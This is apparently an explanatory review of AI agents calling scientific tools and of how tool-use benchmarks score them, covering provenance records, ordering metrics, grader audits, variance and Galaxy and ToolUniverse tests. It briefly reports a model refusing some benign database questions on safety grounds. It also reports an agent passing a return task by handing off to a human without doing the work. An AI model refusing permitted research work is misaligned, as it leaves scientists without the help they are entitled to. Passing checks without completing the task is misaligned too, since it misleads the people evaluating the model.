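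The record links each action to the later ones that use its output. If the pressure in the crystal chain turns out to be wrong, a researcher can start a new branch at the adsorption step and keep the stability predictions. The system can also replay a run by reusing the stored outputs. An identical replay therefore shows that the record is complete, but not that the original calculation was correct. Sureshkumar tested the system on deliberately simple workflows, including one small machine-learning analysis, so it's unclear how well it would handle a long scientific project.

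ToolUniverse can also record each call and its inputs, but this logging is optional. Gao and colleagues state that the platform "does not by itself certify scientific correctness".

According to *Research with AI Agents* (2026), the records of complex agents' steps are too long for people to review. Another agent can read them instead. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists used "audit agents" to find the code behind a result, clarify details of an experiment and reproduce findings. Audit agents make long records searchable, but they may miss the same errors as the agents they audit.

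### What scientists want to check

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, reports on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. It groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

Several of the scientists said they check an AI system's answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that find only the studies that support a favored hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. Omitted sources are especially hard to check, because an ordinary record of tool calls doesn't list tools and sources the agent never considered. A registry could help by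 also storing the candidates each search returned.

The interviews can't show how common these concerns are, because there were so few participants and all came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. A separate user study, *From Overload to Insights* (2026), found similar preferences. Its participants were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. They also valued seeing a checklist of the planned steps before the agent began.

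Reviewing the plan probably takes less effort than any other form of human review. A chemist could read the five steps of the crystal chain in a minute and ask which pressure the simulation will use. Catching a problem with the pressure after the run would require searching the record and repeating the simulation. ToolUniverse also lets an agent ask a human expert a question during a run, through a tool named `consult_human_expert`. But the agent has to detect that it needs help, and it usually doesn't after making a silent error.

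Human review also depends on people who could have done the work themselves. The doctoral student could correct the photoluminescence tool because she had spent years doing the analysis by hand. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach students later.

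## How tool use is scored and how far the scores can be trusted

A laboratory choosing between two agents can't review hundreds of runs by hand, so it relies on benchmark scores. Some scores compare the agent's tool chain with an expert-approved reference plan. Others measure only the answer or other output from the run. The choice matters because the same run can score perfectly on one measure and very badly on another.

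### Scores for tools, order and inputs

Let *R* be the set of tools in the reference plan and *A* the set of tools the agent called. Precision and recall work as they do for a search, with *A* in place of the first *k* results. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2|*A* ∩ *R*| / (|*A*| + |*R*|)

It reaches 1 only if the two sets are identical. Calling the same tool twice costs nothing, because a set lists each tool once.

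Liu and Li (2026), in *SkillGraph*, score order separately. They take the tools that appear in both chains and compare every pair. If *c* pairs come in the same order in both chains and *d* pairs come in opposite orders, then:

ordered precision = *c* / (*c* + *d*)

Kendall's τ = (*c* − *d*) / (*c* + *d*)

Kendall's τ is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Liu and Li also check whether the agent started with the right tool, because a chain can have a high τ and still start with the wrong one.

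These order scores partly depend on tool choice, because Liu and Li set τ to 0 whenever the two chains share fewer than two tools. On ToolBench, a general benchmark with about 16,000 tools, the best method in *SkillGraph* had a τ of only 0.096. Its F1 was 0.271, so the chains probably often shared fewer than two tools, and the low τ may reflect missing tools more than a nearly random order.

The simplest score for inputs is the share that match the reference. *ToolLIFT* (2026) describes a more informative check of where each input came from. An input can come from the context or from the output of an earlier tool. A program fails any plan that lacks a required tool or takes an input from the wrong kind of source. If only the values differ from the reference, a language model decides whether the difference matters. In the crystal chain, a CAS number that the agent supplied from memory would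 fail this check even if it were correct.

### Final answers and path length

Even a simple success rate depends on a rule for what counts as correct. On SciAgentBench, Shen and colleagues accept numbers within a tolerance of 0.05 and use GPT-4.1 to check text answers that don't match the answer key exactly.

They also report success weighted by path length (SPL), which takes points off for long runs:

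SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ / max(*P*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of tasks, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the agent solved task *i* and 0 if it didn't, *L*ᵢ is the length of the reference path, and *P*ᵢ is the length of the agent's path. If the reference path has 4 steps, a correct run of 8 steps scores 4/8 = 0.5 and a correct run of 3 steps scores 1. Any wrong answer scores 0.

The two scores rank models differently. GPT-5 had the highest success rate on SciAgentBench (41.3%) but an SPL of 0.24, while o3 solved only 32.0% of the tasks and had the highest SPL, 0.26. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average of about 0.58 per successful run for GPT-5 and 0.81 for o3. GPT-5's lower average is surprising because it made fewer tool calls on average than the tasks have steps. The path length may also include steps in which the model reasons in text.

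Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a low SPL may mean the agent took a different valid route. They describe the score as a measure of alignment with the reference strategy, but the formula compares only lengths. A correct run gets the full score if it is short enough, even if the agent used entirely different tools or guessed the answer without using any.

### Scoring one run of the crystal chain

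Suppose the crystal question also specifies 25°C and 1 bar, and the reference plan runs the five tools in their original order: stability, adsorption, CIF to SMILES, SMILES to CAS, price. In this invented run, an agent makes six calls:

1. It converts the CIF files to SMILES strings.
2. It converts the SMILES strings to CAS numbers.
3. It looks up the prices.
4. It predicts thermal stability with MOFSimplify.
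5. It opens a crystal viewer, which the task doesn't need.
6. It simulates adsorption with RASPA2 at 25°C, but at 10 bar instead of 1.

The agent then names the crystal listed in the answer key. That crystal adsorbs more than 100 mg/g at either pressure, and no other crystal in the batch is both stable and cheap enough.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool choice | 5 of 6 tools | 83% |
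| Recall of tool choice | 5 of 5 tools | 100% |
| F1 | 10/11 | 0.91 |
| Exact match with the reference plan | Different chain | 0 |
| Ordered precision | 4 of 10 pairs | 40% |
| Kendall's τ | (4 − 6)/10 | −0.2 |
| First tool | Converter instead of MOFSimplify | 0 |
| Necessary dependencies respected | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Correct inputs to the five required tools | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Final answer | Matches the key | 1 |
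| SPL | 5/6 | 0.83 |

The order scores are the most misleading. Kendall's τ is negative, although the agent runs both converters before the price lookup, which is the only ordering the task requires. The agent's order may be better than the reference order, since a quick price lookup can rule out expensive crystals before the slow simulation.

The wrong pressure is the only scientific mistake, and it counts as just one wrong input out of seven. In another batch, a stable and cheap crystal might adsorb 60 mg/g at 1 bar and 180 mg/g at 10 bar. The same six calls would then give a wrong answer. Success and SPL would drop to 0, and every other score would stay the same.

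Checking the order against a dependency graph doesn't always solve the problem. *GRAFT* (2026) defines an "edge legality rate", the share of consecutive call pairs that the graph links. If the graph contains only the links this task needs, the invented run scores 2 out of 5, but the reference plan scores only 2 out of 4, because neither MOFSimplify nor RASPA2 passes anything to the next tool. A fair check has to test whether each tool's inputs existed when it ran, no matter how much earlier they were produced.

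### Where reference plans come from

Experts can write the reference plan, as they did for SciAgentBench, which describes each plan as one verified strategy among several possible. Expert time is expensive, so many benchmarks start from a plan written by a language model. For example, GPT-4o wrote SciToolEval's references, and experts then reviewed them.

In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) use a model instead of experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reads the tool descriptions of an MCP server and writes tasks, plans and simulated tool outputs without running any tool. A model judge gave the plans a perfect score for tool choice in 77% of cases, for order in 71% and for inputs in only 42%. An agent that entered the right value could therefore lose points because the answer key was wrong. Karumuri and colleagues call their reliance on model-written answers the most significant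 limitation.

Another source of reference orders is past successful runs, which Liu and Li use. In their example, a user wants to convert dollars to euros. Successful agents tended to fetch the list of supported currencies before calling the converter, so the reference includes both tools in that order. But an agent that already knows the codes USD and EUR may be able to call the converter directly. It would then lose points for skipping a step that earlier agents usually took but the task didn't require.

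*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) builds its reference from tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. This works when agents use the same method. If half of them search the web and half query a database directly, the reference keeps only the tools that both methods share, which may be almost none.

Scoring against any single reference plan penalizes some valid alternatives. An exact match accepts only one of the crystal chain's 20 workable orders, and it rejects even more valid chains if two tools can do the same job. *TIER* (2026) therefore drops the reference path and rewards only what a program can verify: the format of the calls, whether they ran, and whether the answer is correct. Under this rule, all 20 orders earn full marks, and so does the simulation at 10 bar whenever its answer is correct.

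A compromise is to keep the reference plan but use it only for diagnosis. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) builds each reference as a minimal dependency graph, with shortcuts removed. It still gives credit for a correct answer reached by a shorter route, and reports tool choice as a separate score.

### Exact matching, final states and model judges

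Zhang and colleagues, who built SciWorkBench, rate how well three kinds of grader suit different scientific tasks:

| Task | Exact match | Script | Model judge working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | High | High | Medium |
| Structured computation | Low | High | Medium |
| Whole scientific workflow | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings make sense because a database identifier is either right or wrong, a computed number needs a tolerance, and the conclusion of a long analysis can take many forms. But a grader that suits a task in principle may still grade it inaccurately.

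A script can check the final state, meaning the files or database records that a run leaves behind. This check accepts any sequence of tool calls that produces the right result. It is less informative in science, where many tools only look up information and leave the state unchanged. *EnvFactory* (2026) therefore compares both final states and tool calls, and subtracts a penalty for length.

A final-state check also depends on the tools working as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared 34 simulated tools from four benchmarks with their descriptions and confirmed seven defects. One tool in τ²-bench adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but the code that checks this had been disabled. A call for a suspended line added 40 GB and billed the customer $80. In runs the researchers built to trigger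 this defect, the benchmark rewarded the improper refill and failed a repaired version of the tool. None of the benchmark's reference runs trigger the defect, so its effect on published scores is unclear.

In MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's records, when an agent writes to a patient's record, the tool replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but the record doesn't change. The benchmark's paper documents this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader takes the tool's reply as evidence, so the score measures whether the agent wrote the right request.

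### Judging order and inputs with a rubric

A model judge can read an agent's whole run and allow for unusual solutions. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge and prompts it to treat the reference as one solution, "not as the only valid solution". The judge gives an overall score from 0 to 10 and answers three separate questions: whether the agent chose reasonable tools, whether it used them in a reasonable order, and whether it used the results correctly.

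Karumuri and colleagues use a more detailed rubric with four parts. The scores for selection, order and inputs each average several ratings, while the score for use is a single rating:

| Part | What the judge rates |
|---|---|
| Use | Whether the task needed a tool at all |
| Selection | Whether the tools fit the task, are specific enough and cover all of it |
| Order | Whether the sequence is logical, respects dependencies and is efficient |
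| Inputs | Completeness, names, values, types, formats and relevance |

This rubric would score the crystal run very differently from the reference-based methods. The order could earn close to full marks, but the wrong pressure would sharply reduce the score for inputs, because the judge's instructions are to lower related ratings after a serious error. A wrong value also brings the ratings for type, format and relevance down to nearly zero. If completeness and names each got 10 out of 10, the value 3 and the rest 0, the inputs would score 23/60, or 0.38. That reflects the seriousness of the error better than six out of seven does, but it makes the individual ratings less useful, since 10 bar has a valid type and format.

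The score also depends on how its parts are combined. In the test of *Agent Seer*'s own plans, the four parts averaged 0.911. Using only each plan's weakest part gives 0.781. The lower figure is more relevant for a workflow, because choosing tools well can't make up for giving them a wrong input.

Scores from a second judge, another company's Qwen3.5-122B, had a correlation of 0.79 with the first judge's for tool use, but only 0.42 for how coherent the conversation was. Agreement between models doesn't establish that either is right, and Karumuri and colleagues had no human ratings to compare the scores with. It is also unclear which model was the first judge, which is given as Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main text but as Flash Lite, the model that wrote the plans, in captions in the appendix.

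### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between two graders can look impressive when it means very little. Suppose two graders reject nearly every run. They will agree most of the time even if they pick the few runs they accept at random. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

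*AgentLTL* (2026) provides a striking example. A program and a model judge each decided whether an agent's answers had support in its tool results. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so chance alone would produce agreement of

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754

and κ is only 0.09. The two graders were hardly measuring the same thing.

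Model judges can do far better. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions (κ of about 0.90). Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human. The judge worked through a list of specific requirements, which probably helped. All the decisions concerned attempts by one model, Claude Opus 4.8, at 50 tasks, so the judge may be less reliable for agents that fail in other ways.

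### The July 2026 validity audit

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared the graders of four widely used tool-calling benchmarks with human judgment. They ran Kimi K2.6 on τ²-Bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. Three experts read the full record of each run, including every call, result and change of state, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

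| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks | Disagreements with experts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database and checks of the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge compares the reply with expected claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

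Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the 18.5% doesn't mean that scores are off by 18.5 points. On τ²-Bench, the grader failed eight runs that the experts passed and passed three that the experts failed, so the published score was five tasks, or 4.5 points, too low. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the other benchmarks. They also audited only one agent per benchmark, so the audit can't show whether the errors change the ranking of models.

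Experts can be wrong too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two groups of human reviewers agreed on 85.6% of 104 runs (κ = 0.59). That set deliberately included disputed cases, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher. Vaghasiya and colleagues resolved their experts' disagreements through adjudication but don't report how many there were.

#### Why the graders were wrong

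Rule-based graders erred mostly by being too literal. In a sample of 50 BFCL tasks, the benchmark marked 25 runs as failures, 20 of them because the simulator's final state didn't match the expected one. Some of these agents had left out a required action, but others failed over punctuation or a field unrelated to the request. Sometimes the benchmark stopped a run before the agent could correct a mistake.

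An answer key can also be wrong. In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306. The agent made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the right state and answered $708. It failed because the grader searched the reply for the text "1628", a total that includes the canceled flights. The example is about flights, although the audit lists only the retail part of τ²-Bench.

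In another task, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without ever calling the return tool. It passed because the expected result was an unchanged database and no grading rule required a return.

Model judges had different problems. Some gave credit for work the agent hadn't done, or graded the answer without checking the run. LiveMCPBench's grading standard also changes, because for every task a model first writes a new list of key points from the task description, and a second call then grades the run against that list. The benchmark includes steps written by people, but the grader uses them only if the call that writes the list fails. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the one LiveMCPBench recommends.

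#### The 18.9-point spread

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The spread between the best and worst of 23 runs is larger than the difference a typical user would see. The standard deviation is 5.4, so two runs chosen at random would differ by about six points on average. That is still larger than many gaps between neighboring models on a leaderboard.

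Each repetition included a new run by the agent as well as new grading, so the spread can't be blamed on the judge alone. To separate the two, someone would have to grade the same recorded runs repeatedly. The size of the variation is still informative. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of passing each time, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 4.7 points

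Tasks that always passed or always failed would reduce the variation between runs. The observed variation of 5.4 points is slightly above this maximum, which could be chance with only 23 runs. Either very few tasks consistently passed or consistently failed, or something that affects many tasks at once, such as an unavailable server, differed between runs.

#### The proposed remedies

The audit recommends three separate verdicts in place of a single pass or fail: whether the agent called the tools correctly, whether it completed the task, and whether the outcome is verifiably right. Vaghasiya and colleagues put this into practice in their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Programs first test facts about the final state, and the task passes this stage only if every required test does:

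*C* = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₘ

Each *g* is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. A model judge assesses only qualities that a program can't test, such as whether the reply is clear, and it can't overturn a failed test. The benchmark also records whether an agent succeeded on its first attempt or after repairing an error. For the crystal chain, a test could read the pressure from RASPA2's output file, which would catch the 10-bar simulation even if the final answer matched.

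Tool-Veritas's scores matched expert judgments on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and in the other 19 it failed runs that the experts passed. The tasks and most of the models differ from those in the audit, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The remaining errors were also spread unevenly across models. The benchmark passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 of 70 tasks and GPT-4o mini on 58, while the experts passed them on 66 and 64. Despite the high overall agreement, the benchmark showed a gap of eight tasks between the two models where the experts found a gap of two.

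### How much a score can vary by chance

Even a perfect grader leaves uncertainty, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. If an agent answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, a standard 95% interval for its true accuracy (the Wilson interval) is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

A score of 75% on 60 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. With 600 questions, the interval narrows to about 71% to 78%. The calculation treats the questions as a random sample of the work that matters, which is optimistic for a benchmark that developers assembled by hand.

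Small tests can still detect large effects, such as ToolUniverse's gain from 56.7% to 78.3% on 60 LAB-Bench questions. The confidence intervals, 44% to 68% and 66% to 87%, overlap slightly, but the 22-point difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

When two agents answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is usually more precise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends a paired bootstrap for this. A program repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the original ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the agents on each set. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval.

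#### Repeating the same task

Agents also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a programming benchmark, with three models and two kinds of agent software. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They varied even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's output. An improvement of two or three points between single-run scores may therefore be noise.

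In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations explained only 46.1% of the variance in scores. The other 53.9% came from repeating the same configuration. Averaging several runs helps. If the reliability of one run is ρ = 0.461, the reliability of an average of *T* runs is

*T*ρ / (1 + (*T* − 1)ρ)

which is 0.81 for five runs. But repeating tasks doesn't replace adding new ones. With *n* tasks, the squared standard error of a benchmark score is

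(σ*ᵦ*² + σ*ᵥᵥ*²/*T*) / *n*

where σ*ᵦ*² is the variance between tasks and σ*ᵥᵥ*² the variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term.

A laboratory also needs to know how likely an agent is to succeed on every run. If an agent solves a task with probability 0.8 and its runs are independent, it has a 33% chance of succeeding in all five of five runs (0.8⁵) and a 99.97% chance of succeeding in at least one (1 − 0.2⁵). Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, the first as a pessimistic bound and the second as an optimistic one. The optimistic bound may be enough for a researcher who can easily recognize a correct result, but the pessimistic bound is more relevant for an analysis prone to silent errors.

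An agent that averages 80% across a benchmark could pass five runs in a row on anywhere from about 33% to 80% of the tasks. The figure would be 33% if every task had an independent 80% chance of success on each run, and 80% if the agent always solved four fifths of the tasks and never solved the rest. Only repeated runs of each task can distinguish these cases, so *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs every task five times. It first excludes runs that failed for technical reasons, such as exhausted credit, and treats the absence of any tool calls as one possible sign of such a failure. This sign is ambiguous because agents also commonly skip necessary tools by mistake.

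### Whether benchmark tools resemble real ones

Benchmark developers choose tools that work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested a random sample instead. The official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers on August 22, 2026. Afsar drew 400 from those that run on the user's own computer and install through npm, a common package manager, then tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords.

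| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and responded | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start or respond | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Of 24 hand-picked, well-known servers, 16 (66.7%) started. A second attempt might have started some of the failed servers, so the 48.8% start rate is a minimum. The sample also leaves out remote servers, which make up about half of the registry. The sample is weak evidence about a curated scientific registry such as ToolUniverse, but an agent that picks servers from the open registry will encounter failures that most benchmarks have filtered out.

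The servers that did start offered 2,766 tools, none with a seriously malformed list of inputs. Afsar compared the wording of the tools' names and descriptions with that of the tools in two benchmarks. After removing exact copies, Afsar found that 2.8% of the real tools had a near-duplicate, compared with 16.7% in BFCL and 0.3% in UltraTool. Near-duplicate pairs among the real tools always came from the same server, while nearly all those in BFCL came from different tasks.

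A benchmark can therefore contain too much repetition or too little. But the comparison counts shared words, so it misses tools that do the same job under different descriptions. Such tools cause much of the difficulty in choosing scientific tools, as with ToolUniverse's two sources of protein structures.

#### Tools that change after the benchmark is built

Real tools also change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. In a separate group of remote servers, the share that responded fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

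To measure the effect on agents, they took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and wrote 201 tasks for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then edited the servers' code in several rounds, making one of 11 kinds of change each time, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description. It had instructions to preserve what the tools could already do, and another model tested the results. Twelve agents attempted the tasks with the original servers and again after three and five rounds of changes. A model judge scored them from 1 to 10:

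| Model | Original tools | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The three best models were practically tied on the original tools, but after five rounds Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead. A benchmark with fixed tools would not have shown this difference, which matters in daily use.

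Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by an average of 0.96 points, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing a tool had little effect. In one case, a user wanted morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool originally accepted city names, and the agent found every train. The rewritten description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between one pair of stations, and missed the rest. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although the old call would presumably still have worked.

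Each run began with the current descriptions, and the agent had no record of the earlier ones, so it had nothing to adapt from. Liu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the lower scores as a failure to adapt. Task selection could also explain the lower scores. The developers kept only tasks that seemed solvable with the original tools and tested them by having agents attempt them, so the tasks suited those tools unusually well.

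A check with real versions supports this reading. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions of 50 servers and 6.63 with historical ones. In the simulation, scores were instead lower on newer tools, but in both tests agents did best with the tools for which the developers had written the tasks. A published score may thus be too high for a laboratory with different tools or newer versions of the same ones, even if the grader is accurate and the number of runs is large.

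## What tests of whole scientific workflows show

A laboratory wants correct analyses, so the most relevant tests have agents carry out whole scientific workflows. In most of these tests, every agent has the same tools, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contribute. A few tests keep the agent the same and change the tools.

### The same agents with and without ToolUniverse

Gao and colleagues tested two agents, Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (using GPT-5.5), on questions from LAB-Bench. Each agent answered the questions with and without access to ToolUniverse. Sixty of the questions require searching biomedical databases. Another 70 are about DNA or protein sequences and have definite answers.

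| Agent | Database questions, without | Database questions, with | Sequence questions, without | Sequence questions, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 56.7% | 78.3% | 94.3% | 99.5% |
| Codex | 81.1% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

The registry helped most with the database questions, where Claude Code gained 21.6 points (13 more correct answers out of 60). Both agents gained about five points on the sequence questions, which left less room for improvement. With ToolUniverse, both agents also beat Biomni's published scores of 74.4% and 81.9% on the same questions, though part of that lead may come from the underlying models.

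These gains reflect both access to data and tool selection. ToolUniverse lets an agent query databases through ready-made tools, but the agent still has to find the right one. A third condition, in which the agent received exactly the right tools for each question, would separate the two effects. If Claude Code scored 90% in that condition, for example, about 12 percentage points of its remaining errors would come from finding and choosing tools. Zhang ran such a test with everyday apps, but Gao and colleagues didn't run one with ToolUniverse.

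The choice of agent mattered about as much as the registry. Codex without ToolUniverse answered more database questions correctly than Claude Code with it, partly because Opus 4.8 refused some questions on safety grounds and the grader marked each refusal wrong. Gao and colleagues don't report how many questions Opus 4.8 refused in each condition, so some of its gain with tools could come from refusing less often.

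The Codex comparison has a different weakness, because the prompt with the registry also told Codex to use tools, while the prompt without it contained only the question. Still, Codex's scores varied little over three runs (standard deviation at most 3.5 points), and both agents improved on both sets of questions. This is good evidence that the registry helps when the answer is in a database. Such questions may be a favorable case for tools, which raised the average score on SciAgentBench by only five points.

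### Galaxy's tools or the agent's own code

An agent without a registry can also write its own programs. *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* (Qiu, Lyra and Goecks, 2026) compared the two approaches. Galaxy is an open platform that offers thousands of tools for analyzing biological data, along with the computers to run them.

They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) in the same agent software on 160 tasks. Each model did every task three times with Galaxy and three times with its own code, for a total of 3,840 runs. These are the averages over the four models:

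| Benchmark | Tasks | With Galaxy | With own code | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% | Assemble a complete mitochondrial sequence |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% | Count significant results under two statistical corrections |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% | Identify the species and tissues in a single-cell dataset |

The averages, weighted by the number of tasks, are 87.9% with Galaxy and 87.4% with custom code, a difference of about 11 runs in 1,920. The gap on WorkflowBench is larger, but it comes from only ten tasks. The team also built those tasks from Galaxy's workflow repository, so Galaxy was certain to have suitable tools for them.

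The two conditions overlapped more than the table suggests, because Galaxy lets users write their own small tools and the agents did so in roughly 30% to 40% of tasks. The test therefore compares custom code with a mixture of custom code and ready-made tools. Qiu and colleagues say that agents wrote tools when Galaxy's were not sufficient. But an agent that overlooked a suitable tool would also write its own, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the registry lacked a tool or the agent failed to find it.

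Wrong answers usually came from a mix of missing biomedical knowledge and technical mistakes. In one task, agents had to find the outlier among ten files of sequence data. Most struggled to think of an analysis that would help, and those that ran one did so in a way that didn't expose the outlier. An agent that chooses a useless analysis makes a selection error before it searches the registry, so better tool descriptions would not prevent the error.

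Agents often used different tools for the same analysis and got the same result. A score based on one reference plan would have marked many of these correct runs as wrong.

### Eight attempts at one published analysis

An earlier test, Galaxy Project's *Eight LLMs, one RNA-seq dataset* (2026), includes cost figures, which the September test does not. Agents reanalyzed a published study of *Candida auris*, a fungus that infects people. The study had identified a gene, SCF1, that helps the fungus stick to surfaces. The test covered seven models in eight runs, two of them with GPT-5.5. The instructions named the two Galaxy workflows to use, so the agents didn't have to choose the main tools.

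All six runs that finished reproduced the main finding that SCF1 was far less active in the strains that stick poorly. Its activity was about 110 to 170 times lower in those strains (a log₂ fold change between −6.8 and −7.4).

Model fees ranged from $2.82 to $131.83, while computing on Galaxy's public server was free. The most expensive run was the most thorough and produced labelled figures and a polished report, but the cheapest reached the same scientific conclusion. A laboratory may therefore be able to use a cheap model for a standard analysis with named workflows, although this evidence comes from only one dataset.

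The worst scientific mistake was using the wrong gene identifier. The original study listed the gene SCF1 as B9J08_001458, but a newer version of the genome had renumbered the genes. Two models removed a zero from the old identifier, which produced the valid identifier of a different gene. That gene showed no change in activity, so the models reported that SCF1 was unaffected before they found the error. The correct identifier, B9J08_03708, has no obvious connection to the old one, and finding it requires comparing protein sequences. Galaxy's connection for agents had no tool for converting identifiers between genome versions.

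The two failed runs stalled while preparing the data. Other problems came from the software around the models. Some agents waited silently for up to two hours, and some tools reported success even though details of a failure were hidden in the result. Galaxy Project has fixed the most common fault on its side, which left an unfilled placeholder in a tool's command.

### Registries versus written code

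Accuracy gives a laboratory little reason to prefer Galaxy over custom code, so other considerations have to decide.

The strongest argument for a registry is reproducibility. In the fungus study, two runs of the unmodified workflows with the same settings gave results that agreed to twelve decimal places. By contrast, GPT-5.5 changed its method from run to run when it wrote its own code for the photoluminescence data. A laboratory can also save an agent's code and rerun it, which should give the same result if the software environment stays the same. The advantage of a registry is that another agent or laboratory can use exactly the same method without the first agent's code.

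Maintenance is another argument for using tools from a registry instead of newly written scripts. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) reports on scientists who use coding agents to modernize research software. Many widely used tools began as code written for a paper by small academic teams with little engineering support. Agents make such code quicker to write and repair, but the report concludes that long-term stewardship remains essential. Someone has to correct errors and keep a program working as its dependencies change. A registry's maintainers can do this once for all users, while a script that an agent wrote for a single project may have nobody to maintain it.

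Galaxy also provides high-performance computing, and its interface helps scientists see what an agent did. This makes the method easier to check, because a researcher can recognize a familiar tool and its settings faster than they can read several hundred lines of new code.

An agent that can write code doesn't need the registry to contain a tool for every step. It can write a missing format converter, for example. The frequent use of custom tools in the Galaxy test suggests that even thousands of ready-made tools don't cover everything a workflow needs. But the agent may also write its own version of a calculation that needs an established method, and a plausible script can contain a scientific error that nobody has tested for.

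For most laboratories, it is probably best to use maintained tools for established calculations, such as a simulation or a statistical test, and custom code for the small steps between them. In the crystal chain, the agent would run RASPA2 for adsorption but could write code to sort the results by price.

Registries can also offer whole workflows. ToolUniverse has more than 130 "research skills", prepared procedures that combine several tools. In one demonstration, a user asked which genes change in airway cells treated with dexamethasone, a steroid. The skill loaded data on 63,677 genes in eight samples, accounted for differences between donors and ran DESeq2, a standard statistical program. It found 4,028 changed genes, including the one the original study had followed up. The agent mainly has to recognize which skill fits the question, because experts have already chosen and ordered the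 tools.

### Corral: the tools, the model and the agent's design

Developers can also change how the agent works without changing its tools. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* (2025) introduces Corral, a set of four expert-designed test environments for chemistry and materials science that cover molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. The study compared ReAct agents with agents that use a model's structured format for tool calls.

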